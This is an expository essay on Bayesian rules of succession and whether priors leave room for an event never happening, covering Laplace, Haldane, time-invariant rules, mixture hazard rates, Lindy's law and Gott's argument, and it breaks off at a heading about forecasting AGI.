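*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) uses the Goldbach conjecture as its example. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, or for about 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers. Laplace's rule gives an even chance of a counterexample among the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers and makes one certain eventually, but few mathematicians would accept either conclusion.

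Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work on probability in England, addressed this objection in 1847. He considered a case in which someone has examined 100 instances, all alike, and 1,000 remain. The rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but he defended the calculation because it covers only what he called pure induction, in which we know only that the thing has happened so many times in a row. Our actual confidence also draws on other knowledge, such as the belief that nature follows uniform laws, so he regarded the rule's figures as minimums.

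Laplace gave the same warning about his own notorious example. He counted 1,826,213 sunrises in five thousand years of history and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1. As Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons, but his critics often left that sentence out.

In *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1918), the English philosopher C. D. Broad examined the problem with a finite number of cases. He imagined a bag of N counters in which every number of white ones from 0 to N is equally likely. If someone draws m counters without putting any back and all are white, the next is white with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), exactly as in Laplace's rule, and the whole bag is white with probability (m + 1)/(N + 1). After a thousand white draws from a bag of a million,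 the chance that all the counters are white is only 0.1 percent.

Observation gives less support to natural laws than to claims about the bag. People have examined only a tiny fraction of all past, present and future crows, so Broad calls the probability that all crows are black "vanishingly small". He concludes that the laws of probability cannot justify our confidence in any law of nature without a further premise about the world.

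Broad's second objection is that past years are not a fair sample of a class that includes future years, because next year's events could not have been among those already observed. When someone draws counters from a bag, by contrast, the next counter was there all along and could have been drawn earlier. If he is right, even the figure 1/(n + 2) for next year has no support.

Laplace's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that θ stays constant. As Zabell recounts, W. E. Johnson and Bruno de Finetti later replaced that assumption with exchangeability, the judgement that the order of successes and failures does not matter. A forecaster who thinks the future will differ from the past should not assume exchangeability. Even if she does, she still has to choose a prior for θ, and that choice determines whether the event has any chance of never occurring.

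Zabell traces the zero to the uniform prior. For a bag of N balls, "all white" is one of N + 1 equally likely possibilities, so its prior probability is 1/(N + 1). This goes to zero as N grows without limit, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Anyone who adopts a uniform prior is therefore already certain that the generalisation is false, even though the prior looks neutral.

De Morgan's defence therefore works better for the next trial than for the whole future. Someone who knows only that n trials have failed may have no better figure than 1/(n + 2) for the next one. But she has no grounds for ruling out θ = 0. Treating the rule's figures as minima doesn't help, because its figure for the chance that the event never occurs is zero, and a minimum of zero is compatible with any chance. De Morgan took a stricter position in 1838, when he wrote that no finite experience could give any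 probability to a claim about all time to come. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must treat every exceptionless law as false.

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and statistician, wrote in 1939 that the low confidence the rule implies "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had already proposed fixing this, in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923, by giving the general law a positive prior probability of its own. Zabell finds the idea in the first of these papers, and Wagenmakers and colleagues cite the second, from 1921.

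### Haldane's remedy

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a formula in 1932. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit him with a mixed prior, which puts a lump of probability on one exact value of θ and spreads the rest smoothly over other values.

Haldane's example came from plant breeding. *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12. When they do, the expected share of offspring with a new combination of the two traits is exactly one half. Otherwise it can be anything from zero to one half. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the prior on exactly one half and spread the other 1/12 over the lower values. If 160 of 400 seedlings have new combinations, the probability of exactly one half falls from 92 percent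 to under 3 percent.

Haldane's prior for a general law gives half the probability to the law and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible values of θ. For an event that has not happened yet, the law is "it never happens", or θ = 0, and the calculation takes three steps.

1. If the event never happens, n failures in a row have probability 1. If θ is uniform, they have probability 1/(n + 1). The failures therefore favour never by a factor of n + 1.
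2. The prior odds were even, so the odds on never are now n + 1 to 1, and its probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The uniform alternative keeps the remaining 1/(n + 2).
3. The next trial can succeed only under the uniform alternative, where Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2). The overall chance of success is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)².

Under Laplace's rule the chance of success on the next trial falls in proportion to 1/n, and under Haldane's in proportion to 1/n². The first has an infinite sum and the second a finite one. Haldane's chances from the first trial onwards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, with a total of about 0.645, so the bounds from the criterion put the chance of never between 35.5 and 52.5 percent. Multiplying out the chances of failure gives the exact figure. Because 1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k²,

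(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/K²) = (K + 1)/(2K).

The other factors cancel, and the limit as K grows is exactly 1/2. This must equal the prior probability Haldane gave to the event never occurring, because a series of forecasts that follows Bayes' theorem preserves the probability it started with.

The difference is large even over short runs. After ten failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of at least one success in the next eleven trials, and Haldane's gives 1 in 24.

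The prior weight on never need not be a half. If it is π, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

(1 − π)/((n + 2)(nπ + 1)).

Wagenmakers and colleagues give this formula as a correction to the one in Haldane's paper, which has 1 instead of 1 − π in the numerator, probably because of a misprint. The table compares Laplace's rule with Haldane's for π = 50 percent and π = 1 percent.

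| Failures so far | Laplace: next trial succeeds | π = 50%: next trial succeeds | π = 50%: probability of never | π = 1%: next trial succeeds | π = 1%: probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.49% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.009% | 91% |

With a prior weight of 1 percent on the event never occurring, the forecast stays close to Laplace's for the first ten failures. It falls to about half of Laplace's after a hundred failures, when nπ (the number of failures times the prior weight) reaches one, and to less than a tenth after a thousand.

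With even prior odds, ten failures make never 92 percent likely, which seems far too fast for most events. This happens because the uniform alternative puts half of its probability on values of θ above 50 percent. It therefore makes an early success likely, and a short run of failures counts heavily against it. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider alternatives that lie closer to the general law. If the alternative puts more weight on small values of θ, so that it gives the first trial a 1/(α + 1) chance of success, then n failures multiply the odds of never by only n/α + 1. With α = 100, ten failures raise the probability of never from 50 to 52 percent. The chance of success on the next trial still falls as 1/n² in the long run, and the initial probability of never is still one half.

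Jeffreys published his own version in 1933, for a finite population. He gave a third of the prior to "always", a third to "never" and a third to everything in between. In an endless series of trials, these weights give the first trial a 50% chance of success. A failure then rules out "always". The other two hypotheses began with equal weights, as in Haldane's prior, so every later forecast matches Haldane's. The initial chance that the event never occurs is one third. Wagenmakers and colleagues instead try weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half. These give a one-quarter initial chance of never and, after n failures (n ≥ 1), a 2/((n + 2)(n + 3)) chance of success on the next trial.

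Each of these priors thus returns the chance of never that its author put in. Rathmanner and Hutter ask why only the end points should get a lump of probability, when "exactly half" might also be a sensible hypothesis. They consider dropping the lumps and speaking only of θ being very close to an end point, but reject this because a claim such as "all ravens are black" would then have no usable probability. Zabell argues that withholding a lump amounts to being certain that the law is false. This is a good reason to make π positive, but it doesn't determine how large π should be. Haldane could get his 11/12 by counting chromosomes, but a forecaster of a one-off event usually has nothing comparable to count.

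### When time does not come in trials

Laplace's rule needs a count of trials, but a period of time can be divided into any number of them. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with two seismologists who have records of a decade without earthquakes and want to know the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because the first seismologist's prior gave a quiet decade a 50 percent chance, while the second's gave it only 1 in 11. Dividing the decade into ever more trials brings the answer down toward one half.

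Sevilla and Erdil therefore replace the chance per trial with a rate λ, the average number of events per year. They want a prior for λ that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years, which requires a density proportional to 1/λ. This prior is improper, meaning its total weight is infinite. It puts infinite weight both on rates near zero and on very high rates.

This is not a problem once the event has happened. After S events in T years, the estimated chance of no event in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^S. Sevilla and Erdil used the dates of the last three Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more to estimate a chance of about 38 percent that no other would strike in the following 7.5 years.

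If the event has never happened, S is zero and the formula gives 1 for every t, so with probability one the event never occurs. The prior puts infinite weight both on high rates and on rates near zero. Multiplying it by exp(−λT), the chance of T years without the event at rate λ, makes the total weight on rates above any fixed positive level finite. The weight near λ = 0 stays infinite because the factor there is almost 1, so the rates above that level have probability zero.

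If a century has passed without the event and the forecaster excludes all rates below one in a million a year, the chance that the next century also passes without it is 92 percent. With a cut-off of one in a trillion, the chance is 97 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the cut-off goes to zero. In that limit the event is certain never to happen, but with any positive cut-off, however small, it is certain to happen eventually, because its rate cannot be lower than the cut-off.

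Sevilla and Erdil call the result absurd and repair it by adding one virtual success, so that the forecaster calculates as if the event had happened once. This multiplies the weight on each rate by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves a finite total. The chance of no event in t more years becomes

T/(T + t).

After a century without the event, the chance that it doesn't happen is 50 percent over the next century and 9 percent over the next thousand years. This chance goes to zero as the period gets longer, so the event eventually happens with probability one. The hazard rate is 1/(T + t), as in the Pareto distribution, where T is the time that had already passed without the event and t is the time since then.

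If the rule adds only a fraction s of a virtual success, the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is (T/(T + t))^s. For s = 0.1, a quiet century has a 93 percent chance of being followed by another, but the chance of no event still falls toward zero as t grows. The chance that the event never occurs is 0 for every positive s and 1 when s is zero, so no choice of s gives a value in between.

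Sevilla and Erdil also derive T/(T + t) in two other ways. One takes the limit of Laplace's rule as trials get ever shorter, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. The other uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Their version includes only programs that print some number of zeros and then ones forever, so it assumes that a one will eventually appear. They remark that all rules of succession share this assumption, but Haldane's does not. If they had included a program that prints only zeros, its probability would have grown with every zero observed.

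They also warn that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule is unsuitable when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations. A forecast over unlimited time always does, so this second warning applies to the rule's implication that the event must eventually happen.

Haldane's lump of probability doesn't carry over easily to continuous time. If the prior probability of no earthquake ever is one half, the quiet decade raises it to 67 percent when treated as one trial, 92 percent when treated as ten yearly trials, and 99.97 percent when treated as daily trials. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches 100 percent after any quiet period, because a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake in each tiny trial implies that one would happen almost at once. To get a sensible answer, the forecaster has to decide both how likely the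 rate is to be zero and how high it would probably be if it isn't, and a record with no events cannot settle either.

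## Which beliefs about the chance of success leave room for never?

Laplace's prior rules out "never" and Haldane's allows it because of a general result about unknown but constant chances. Suppose that every trial has the same chance of success p and that the trials are independent given p. A forecaster who doesn't know p assigns n failures in a row a probability equal to the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over her prior:

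S(n) = E[(1 − p)ⁿ].

If p is zero, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every n. If p is above zero, it shrinks to zero as n grows. In the limit only the prior weight on p = 0 remains, so

chance of never = prior probability that p is exactly zero.

Statisticians call such a lump of probability on a single value a point mass.

The step to the limit needs a proof, because (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks very slowly when p is tiny. Choose a small number ε. Let π be the prior weight on zero and w(ε) the weight on values above zero but below ε. The zero value contributes exactly π to the average, the values just above it contribute at most w(ε), and all the others together contribute at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Hence

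π ≤ S(n) ≤ π + w(ε) + (1 − ε)ⁿ.

As n grows, the last term vanishes, so the limit of S(n) lies between π and π + w(ε). This holds for every ε. Since no positive value of p lies below every ε, w(ε) goes to zero as ε shrinks, so the limit is π. By the same argument, in continuous time with a constant but unknown rate λ, S(t) = E[exp(−λt)] tends to the prior probability that λ is zero.

A forecaster who spreads all her belief about the chance of success, p, smoothly between zero and one in a trillion is certain that the event will happen eventually. Another forecaster, who is 99 percent sure that p is one half and puts the remaining 1 percent on zero, gives a 1 percent chance that the event never happens.

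Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this result to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. The event is a catastrophic software failure, which must not occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. There might be a thousand test flights before certification. Under Laplace's rule, a thousand flights without a failure give about a one in 100,000 chance that the next hundred million will also be free of failures. But if the engineers are 99 percent confident that the software contains no relevant fault, the chance of no failure is at least 99 percent for any number of flights. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, over a long enough future, the worst-case chance of no failure falls to the smallest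 probability of fault-free software that fits the assessor's beliefs and the test record.

Nobody can observe p, and a reader may doubt that a one-off event has one. In 1931 de Finetti proved that if a forecaster judges an endless series of trials exchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter, her forecasts match those of someone with a prior over an unknown p, the long-run share of successes. She doesn't need to believe that p exists. For a one-off event, she has to imagine the trials continuing after the first success. Under exchangeability, the probability of getting a few early successes and a long-run share of zero is zero, although Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that the two seem compatible. A lone success, for example, would have to be equally likely at each of infinitely many positions, and infinitely many equal probabilities can total one or less only if each is zero.

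### Why the forecast falls when nothing in the world changes

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has the same chance of happening every year, either 10 percent or 1 percent, and considers the two rates equally likely. Her forecast for the first year is the average, 5.5 percent. A year without the event has a 99 percent chance under the low rate and a 90 percent chance under the high one, so each such year multiplies the odds in favor of the low rate by 1.1.

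| Quiet years so far | Credence in the 10% rate | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.08% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 1.001% |

The true rate is the same in every row, and only her opinion of it changes. Her forecast levels off at 1 percent, so she remains certain that the event will happen.

Engineers have seen this effect in machines. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, Proschan (2000, first published in 1963) examined air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled data suggested that the failure rate fell with time, but each airplane had a constant rate, which differed from one airplane to another. In *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, Mi (1998) explains that units with high failure rates drop out first, so the share with low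 rates grows. The mix of units physically changes in a fleet, whereas for a one-off event only the forecaster's credences change.

In continuous time the speed of the decline has a neat formula. Her hazard rate h(t) is her average of λ after t quiet years, and differentiating it gives

h′(t) = −Var(λ | no event by t).

Her forecast falls at a rate equal to the variance of her current beliefs about λ. If she is sure of λ, the variance is zero and she learns nothing from years without the event. In the example the variance starts at 0.045², or about 0.002, so the forecast initially falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

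A forecast that mixes hypotheses also cannot rise if the yearly probability under each hypothesis stays level or falls, as Langberg, León and colleagues prove in *Extreme Points of the Class of Discrete Decreasing Failure Rate Life Distributions*.

### How the prior near zero sets the speed of decline

Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005) prove in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* that the long-run hazard rate depends only on how the prior behaves near the lowest rate it allows. If the prior density of the rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) near zero, for some positive a, the hazard rate at time t approaches a/t.

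After t quiet years, the forecaster has nearly excluded rates far above 1/t. The prior weight on rates below 1/t is proportional to 1/t^a, so S(t) also falls in proportion to 1/t^a, and its hazard rate is a/t. For a gamma prior, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)exp(−bλ), the hazard rate is exactly a/(b + t). The counterpart for separate trials is a beta prior, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After n failures, the next trial's chance of success is a/(a + b + n), which is Laplace's rule when a and b are both one.

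One forecaster thinks all rates from zero to 10 percent a year are equally likely, and another thinks the same of rates from zero to 1 percent. Their hazard rates start at 5 and 0.5 percent a year. After a hundred years without the event, the rates are 1.0 and 0.42 percent, and after a thousand both are 0.1 percent. Both priors are flat near zero, so a is one.

A smaller a concentrates more of the prior near zero. With a = 0.1, the hazard rate approaches 0.1/t, which still makes the event certain to occur eventually. A prior needs a point mass at zero to leave a chance that the event never occurs, because a density leaves none, however tightly it concentrates there.

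If the prior excludes all rates below some positive m, the hazard rate levels off at m. Finkelstein and Esaulova describe the general pattern in terms of populations, where the weakest members die out first and the population's failure rate approaches that of the strongest.

Now put a point mass π on zero and spread the remaining 1 − π according to a gamma prior. The chance of no event by time t is

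S(t) = π + (1 − π)(b/(b + t))^a,

and the hazard rate is

h(t) = (1 − π) a b^a / ((b + t)^(a+1) S(t)).

Since S(t) approaches π, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^(a+1). This exponent is greater than one for every positive a, so the total hazard is finite. Haldane's 1/n² is the case a = 1.

The table gives the hazard rate per year for five priors.

| Prior over the rate | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Chance of never |
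|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 10 | 10% | 5.0% | 0.91% | 0.099% | 0.010% | 0 |
| The same, with 0.1% added to every rate | 10.1% | 5.1% | 1.01% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0 |
| 10% on zero, the rest gamma with a = 1, b = 10 | 9% | 4.1% | 0.41% | 0.008% | 0.00009% | 10% |
| Gamma, a = 0.1, b = 1 | 10% | 0.91% | 0.099% | 0.010% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10% on zero, the rest gamma with a = 0.1, b = 1 | 9% | 0.80% | 0.084% | 0.008% | 0.0008% | 10% |

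The two priors with a = 0.1 give similar forecasts for thousands of years, though one makes the event certain to occur eventually and the other gives a 10 percent chance that it never will. The record can hardly distinguish them, because a long quiet period is almost as likely under very low rates as under "never". A run of t quiet years multiplies the odds on never by ((b + t)/b)^a. A thousand quiet years therefore raise the probability of never from 10 to 92 percent for the forecaster with a = 1, but only to 18 percent for the one with a = 0.1.

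### Exponential decline as a belief about hidden routes

One can also start from a forecast and work out the prior that would produce it. Suppose the hazard rate starts at h₀ and declines exponentially at rate d, so that the chance the event never occurs is exp(−h₀/d). A forecaster who arrived at this curve purely by learning about a constant rate must believe that there are N independent routes to the event, each with the same constant rate d, where N is unknown and follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ = h₀/d. The Poisson distribution is the standard one for counts of rare, unrelated occurrences.

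With N routes, the chance that none has succeeded by time t is exp(−Ndt). Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

S(t) = exp(−θ(1 − exp(−dt))).

The hazard rate is then θd·exp(−dt), which equals h₀·exp(−dt). The chance that the event never occurs is exp(−θ), which is the Poisson probability that there are no routes. A survival function of the form E[exp(−λt)] comes from only one prior on λ, so no other belief about a constant rate produces the same curve.

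Both halves of this equivalence occur in medical statistics. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* uses the declining hazard and describes its inability to rise as an important limitation, though a forecast that changes only through learning about a constant rate can't rise either. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* describes models in which each patient has an unobserved number of causes, each with its own hidden waiting time, and a patient with no causes is cured.

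Suppose h₀ and d are both 10 percent a year, so θ is one. The forecaster begins with a 37 percent credence that there are no routes, 37 percent that there is one, 18 percent that there are two and 8 percent that there are more. Each quiet year makes every additional route less credible by the same factor, so her beliefs about N remain Poisson, with a mean of exp(−dt) after t quiet years. She is 87 percent sure that there are no routes after 20 quiet years, and 99.3 percent sure after 50.

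Her certainty grows this quickly because her prior allows a total rate of zero, 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, but nothing between zero and 10 percent. After a few decades without the event, zero is the only plausible rate left. A forecaster who lowers her figure by a fixed proportion each year, just because it makes the arithmetic easy, has implicitly ruled out a rate of one in a thousand a year. If she thinks such a rate is possible and believes that the true rate is constant, her forecast should eventually fall more slowly.

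The chance that the event never occurs also depends on the assumption that the number of routes follows a Poisson distribution. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* includes some models that instead use a negative binomial distribution, which has a wider spread around the same mean. The probability of no routes is then (1 + φθ)^(−1/φ), where θ is the average number of routes and φ measures the extra spread. With an average of one route, this probability rises from 37 percent under the Poisson distribution to 50 percent for φ = 1 and 70 percent for φ = 5. The forecast hazard rate at the start is 10 percent a year in all three cases.

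### When the true rate can change

The point mass result holds only while the true rate is constant. If it can vary, let Λ(∞) be the true rate's total over all time, which the forecaster doesn't know. Then

chance of never = E[exp(−Λ(∞))],

and this is positive exactly when she gives some probability to a finite total. A constant rate has a total of zero or infinity, so only a rate of zero can leave room for never. A rate that declines in the world itself, perhaps because the easiest attempts come first, can have a finite total without ever being zero.

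If the gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 10 describes the starting rate, and the rate then halves every fifty years, the total hazard over all future time is the starting rate times about 72 years. Averaging over the prior gives a 12 percent chance that the event never occurs, even though the prior has no point mass at zero.

The opposite mistake is to treat a rate that is zero now as if it will always be zero. An event that requires some future invention has no chance of happening today, but a point mass at zero for today's rate adds nothing to the probability that the event never occurs if the rate will later rise and stay above some positive level.

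A forecast rate can fall even when the true rate is rising. Finkelstein and Esaulova analyse a model in which each unit's failure rate is an unknown constant times a known function of age t. If that function rises as a power of age, the failure rate for the mixture eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. They cite an experiment on a mixed sample of miniature light bulbs, in which the overall failure rate first rose and then declined towards zero. Human death rates rise exponentially with age, and under the same model the rate for a mixed population levels off among the very old.

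The trials may also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system simple enough that it may have no faults. A long run of tests without a failure makes two explanations more likely: the system is fault-free, or its tests are perfectly correlated, so that all of them succeed or all of them fail. If they are perfectly correlated, the first success determines the rest, and further tests add no information about how likely that first success was. The distinction matters to an engineer who wants to know the system's failure probability before its first test. It doesn't affect whether the event will ever occur, because perfectly correlated trials that begin without the event will continue without it. In de Finetti's representation, both cases have p = 0.

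### Should zero get a weight of its own?

The theorem does not settle whether a forecaster should put a point mass on zero. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the size of such a mass is arbitrary and cannot be determined from data. He concludes that Jeffreys, who used a point mass to give general laws a nonzero prior probability, moved the problem of induction without solving it.

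Costa is right that quiet years can't determine the size of the point mass at zero. Suppose one forecaster starts with a 1 percent probability that the chance of success is zero, another starts with 10 percent, and they agree about everything else. The second forecaster's odds that the event will never happen start 11 times as high and stay that way after any number of quiet years. But leaving out the point mass amounts to setting its size to zero. Costa endorses Cromwell's rule, which forbids a prior probability of 0 or 1 for any empirical hypothesis, including "this event will never happen." Yet he also accepts Laplace's forecast for the next sunrise, which rests on a prior that breaks this rule.

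Cromwell's rule alone can't settle the matter, because p has uncountably many possible values, and if each had a positive probability, the total would exceed one. Rathmanner and Hutter, who had asked why only a few favoured values should get a point mass, propose giving one to every value that a computer program can calculate, with more weight on those with shorter programs. Zero has a very short program, so it would get a substantial share. This answers the objection to favouring a few values, but the size of zero's share still depends on the programming language.

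Another defence of the point mass concerns what a forecast should depend on. In Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic, the probability of the next outcome depended only on how often that outcome had occurred and on the number of trials, and every general law had probability zero. As Wagenmakers and colleagues recount, later philosophers also let the forecast depend on how many kinds of outcome had appeared, so that laws could have positive probability. A forecaster who thinks a first success would reveal something new about what is possible, beyond adding one to a count, has a reason to prefer the later approach.

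A point mass at zero is easiest to defend when a rate of zero corresponds to a definite state of the world. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth wrote in 1922 (quoted by Zabell) that induction needs some initial probability for the law from a source other than the observed cases. In aviation, Rushby and colleagues take this probability from the checks that engineers make of the requirements and code. A program either contains a relevant fault or doesn't, and these checks provide evidence about that without any flights. Rushby and colleagues also propose testing the numbers by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail, and by counting how many systems in service have never failed.

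For an event that plainly could happen, such as a war between nuclear-armed states using those weapons, it is much harder to say what would make the yearly chance exactly zero and keep it there. A forecaster can still put weight on extremely low rates. If the rate is one in a billion a year, the chance of a million years without such a war is 99.9 percent, which is practically the same as never for any decision that people now face. But if she thinks the rate will stay constant, she must still accept that the war will eventually happen.

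## Does Lindy-style reasoning allow for never?

A forecaster with no view on an event's yearly rate still knows how long the world has gone without it, and some people forecast from that length of time alone. They treat the event's absence as something with a lifetime, like a book that stays in print. The longer it has lasted, the longer they expect it to continue. The usual mathematical versions of this reasoning make the event certain to happen eventually, but the informal idea behind them allows for it never happening.

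### From Lindy's law to the Pareto distribution

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named Lindy's law in 1982, after an anecdote about the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen and predicting comedians' careers. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularized it with the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and is therefore expected to stay in print for another forty. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, calls the pattern anti-aging because expected remaining life grows with age, whereas for most things it shrinks.

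Suppose that the expected remaining life at age t is a times t. It also equals the area under the survival function beyond t, divided by S(t), so

a·t·S(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du.

Differentiating both sides gives a·S(t) + a·t·S′(t) = −S(t), and rearranging gives the hazard rate:

−S′(t)/S(t) = (1 + 1/a)/t.

The cumulative hazard from a starting age t₀ is therefore (1 + 1/a) ln(t/t₀), and

S(t) = (t₀/t)^(1 + 1/a).

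Under Lindy's law, lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution. The hazard rate falls only as 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of lasting forever. The starting age must be positive, because the law would give something brand new no remaining lifetime. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, credits the result to Eliazar. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) apply it to signals from alien technology in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*. Their exponent is one higher because they describe the density of lifetimes rather than the survival function.

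Taleb's rule for books has a = 1, which makes the hazard rate 2/t. A forty-year-old book then has a one in four chance of reaching eighty. Its expected remaining life is forty years, but it has only even odds of lasting another 17, because a few very long-lived books pull up the average. Other writers state the law for the median, so that a thing has even odds of reaching twice its current age. The simplest survival curve that halves with every doubling of age is S(t) = t₀/t, with a hazard rate of 1/t. Ord points out that the two rules can't both hold, since the expected remaining life under the second curve is infinite.

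Both rules assume that the end is certain. If a thing had any chance of lasting forever, its expected remaining life would be infinite at every age, so it could not equal a finite multiple of t. A survival function that halves with every doubling of age also can't level off above zero. The looser claim that remaining life grows with age does allow for a thing that never ends. Ord notes that if the cumulative hazard stays finite, a thing's chance of lasting forever grows as it gets older, and he treats this as a generalisation of the Lindy effect.

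### What could produce the pattern

Taleb attributes the Lindy effect to antifragility, meaning that stresses make some things stronger. Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to produce the effect without anything getting stronger, since a prior that is flat near zero makes the forecast hazard rate approach 1/t. The effect can even appear in things that wear out, as in Finkelstein and Esaulova's mixtures, but it disappears if the true hazard rate grows exponentially.

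Ord also describes a mechanism that Taleb proposed in 2021, in which a thing's robustness wanders at random, with no trend, and the thing fails when its robustness reaches some minimum. The chance of surviving to age t then falls as 1/√t, and the median remaining life is three times the present age.

Small changes to these mechanisms give the event some chance of never occurring. An unknown hazard rate can have some probability of being exactly zero, and the random walk can have an upward trend. If the trend is μ a year, the chance that the walk never reaches the minimum is 1 − exp(−2μB/σ²), where B is the initial distance from the minimum and σ² is the variance of one year's movement. Failure is certain if μ is zero. If 2μB/σ² is 0.1, the thing has a 9.5 percent chance of lasting forever, though its survival curve stays close to that of a walk with no trend for a long time.

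### Gott's argument from a random visit

J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and saw no reason to think that he had come at a special moment in its history. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the same thought to the human species. A visit at a random moment has a 1/(1 + r) chance of falling within the first 1/(1 + r) of a thing's whole life. If it does, the remaining life is at least r times the present age. Hence

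P(the present state outlasts r times its current age) = 1/(1 + r).

The formula gave the Wall an even chance of standing for another eight years and a one in four chance of standing for another 24. It fell after another 20 years. In general, the formula gives something of age T a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The time-invariant rule of succession gives the same chance that an event that hasn't happened in T years won't happen in the next t.

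As r grows, 1/(1 + r) goes to zero, so the end is certain. But the area under this curve from 0 to r is ln(1 + r), which grows without limit, so the expected wait is infinite.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) argues against "forever" itself, using the example of the musical *Cats*, whose slogan was "Now and Forever". If it ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live in the far future and see a show almost as old as the universe. The audiences of 1993, who saw a young show, would then be very special, so Gott concluded that *Cats* was unlikely to run forever.

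The physicist Carlton Caves denies that seeing something at a random moment is enough to forecast how long it will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) accepts that a thing of unknown age is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. But a thing that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be in progress when someone looks and, if it is in progress, half as likely to be at any particular age. These factors cancel, so learning the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than that age. The rest of the forecast has to come from the prior, and Gott's formula follows only if the prior density of the lifetime T is proportional to 1/T².

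An earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), reaches this result more directly. A thing is still in progress at age t exactly when its lifetime is longer than t, so a thing that lasts forever is in progress at every age. If the forecaster gives never a nonzero prior probability, her credence in it therefore grows with age, equalling S(∞)/S(t) at age t, and the *Cats* argument has no force against it.

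Gott replies that Caves's correction applies to a forecaster who has data on comparable lifetimes, but not to one who doesn't know even their rough scale. He recommends that the second forecaster use a prior on the lifetime T proportional to 1/T, which becomes 1/T² after his adjustment for a random visit. This prior covers only finite lifetimes, so it assumes that the event eventually occurs. If she keeps the 1/T prior but drops the adjustment, as Caves would, lifetimes beyond any finite limit get infinite weight and the state lasts forever with probability one.

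Gott also cites his record of predictions. Of 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, 295 left office within the formula's 95 percent confidence range, 17 fell outside it, and one case was still undecided in 2003. Ord explains why such a record proves little. If the ages are a random sample, using each present age as the estimate of remaining life is too high half the time and too low half the time for any distribution of lifetimes, even a human one. The estimate can still be very inaccurate for a case of known age. In 1999 Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favor, that each of six dogs over ten years old would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves reports that he would have won all six. Gott responds that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

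The absence of AGI is also a single case of known age. Unlike a dog's life, it has no agreed natural timescale, and Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the best bet when a forecaster can't identify any timescale.

### Seventy years without AGI

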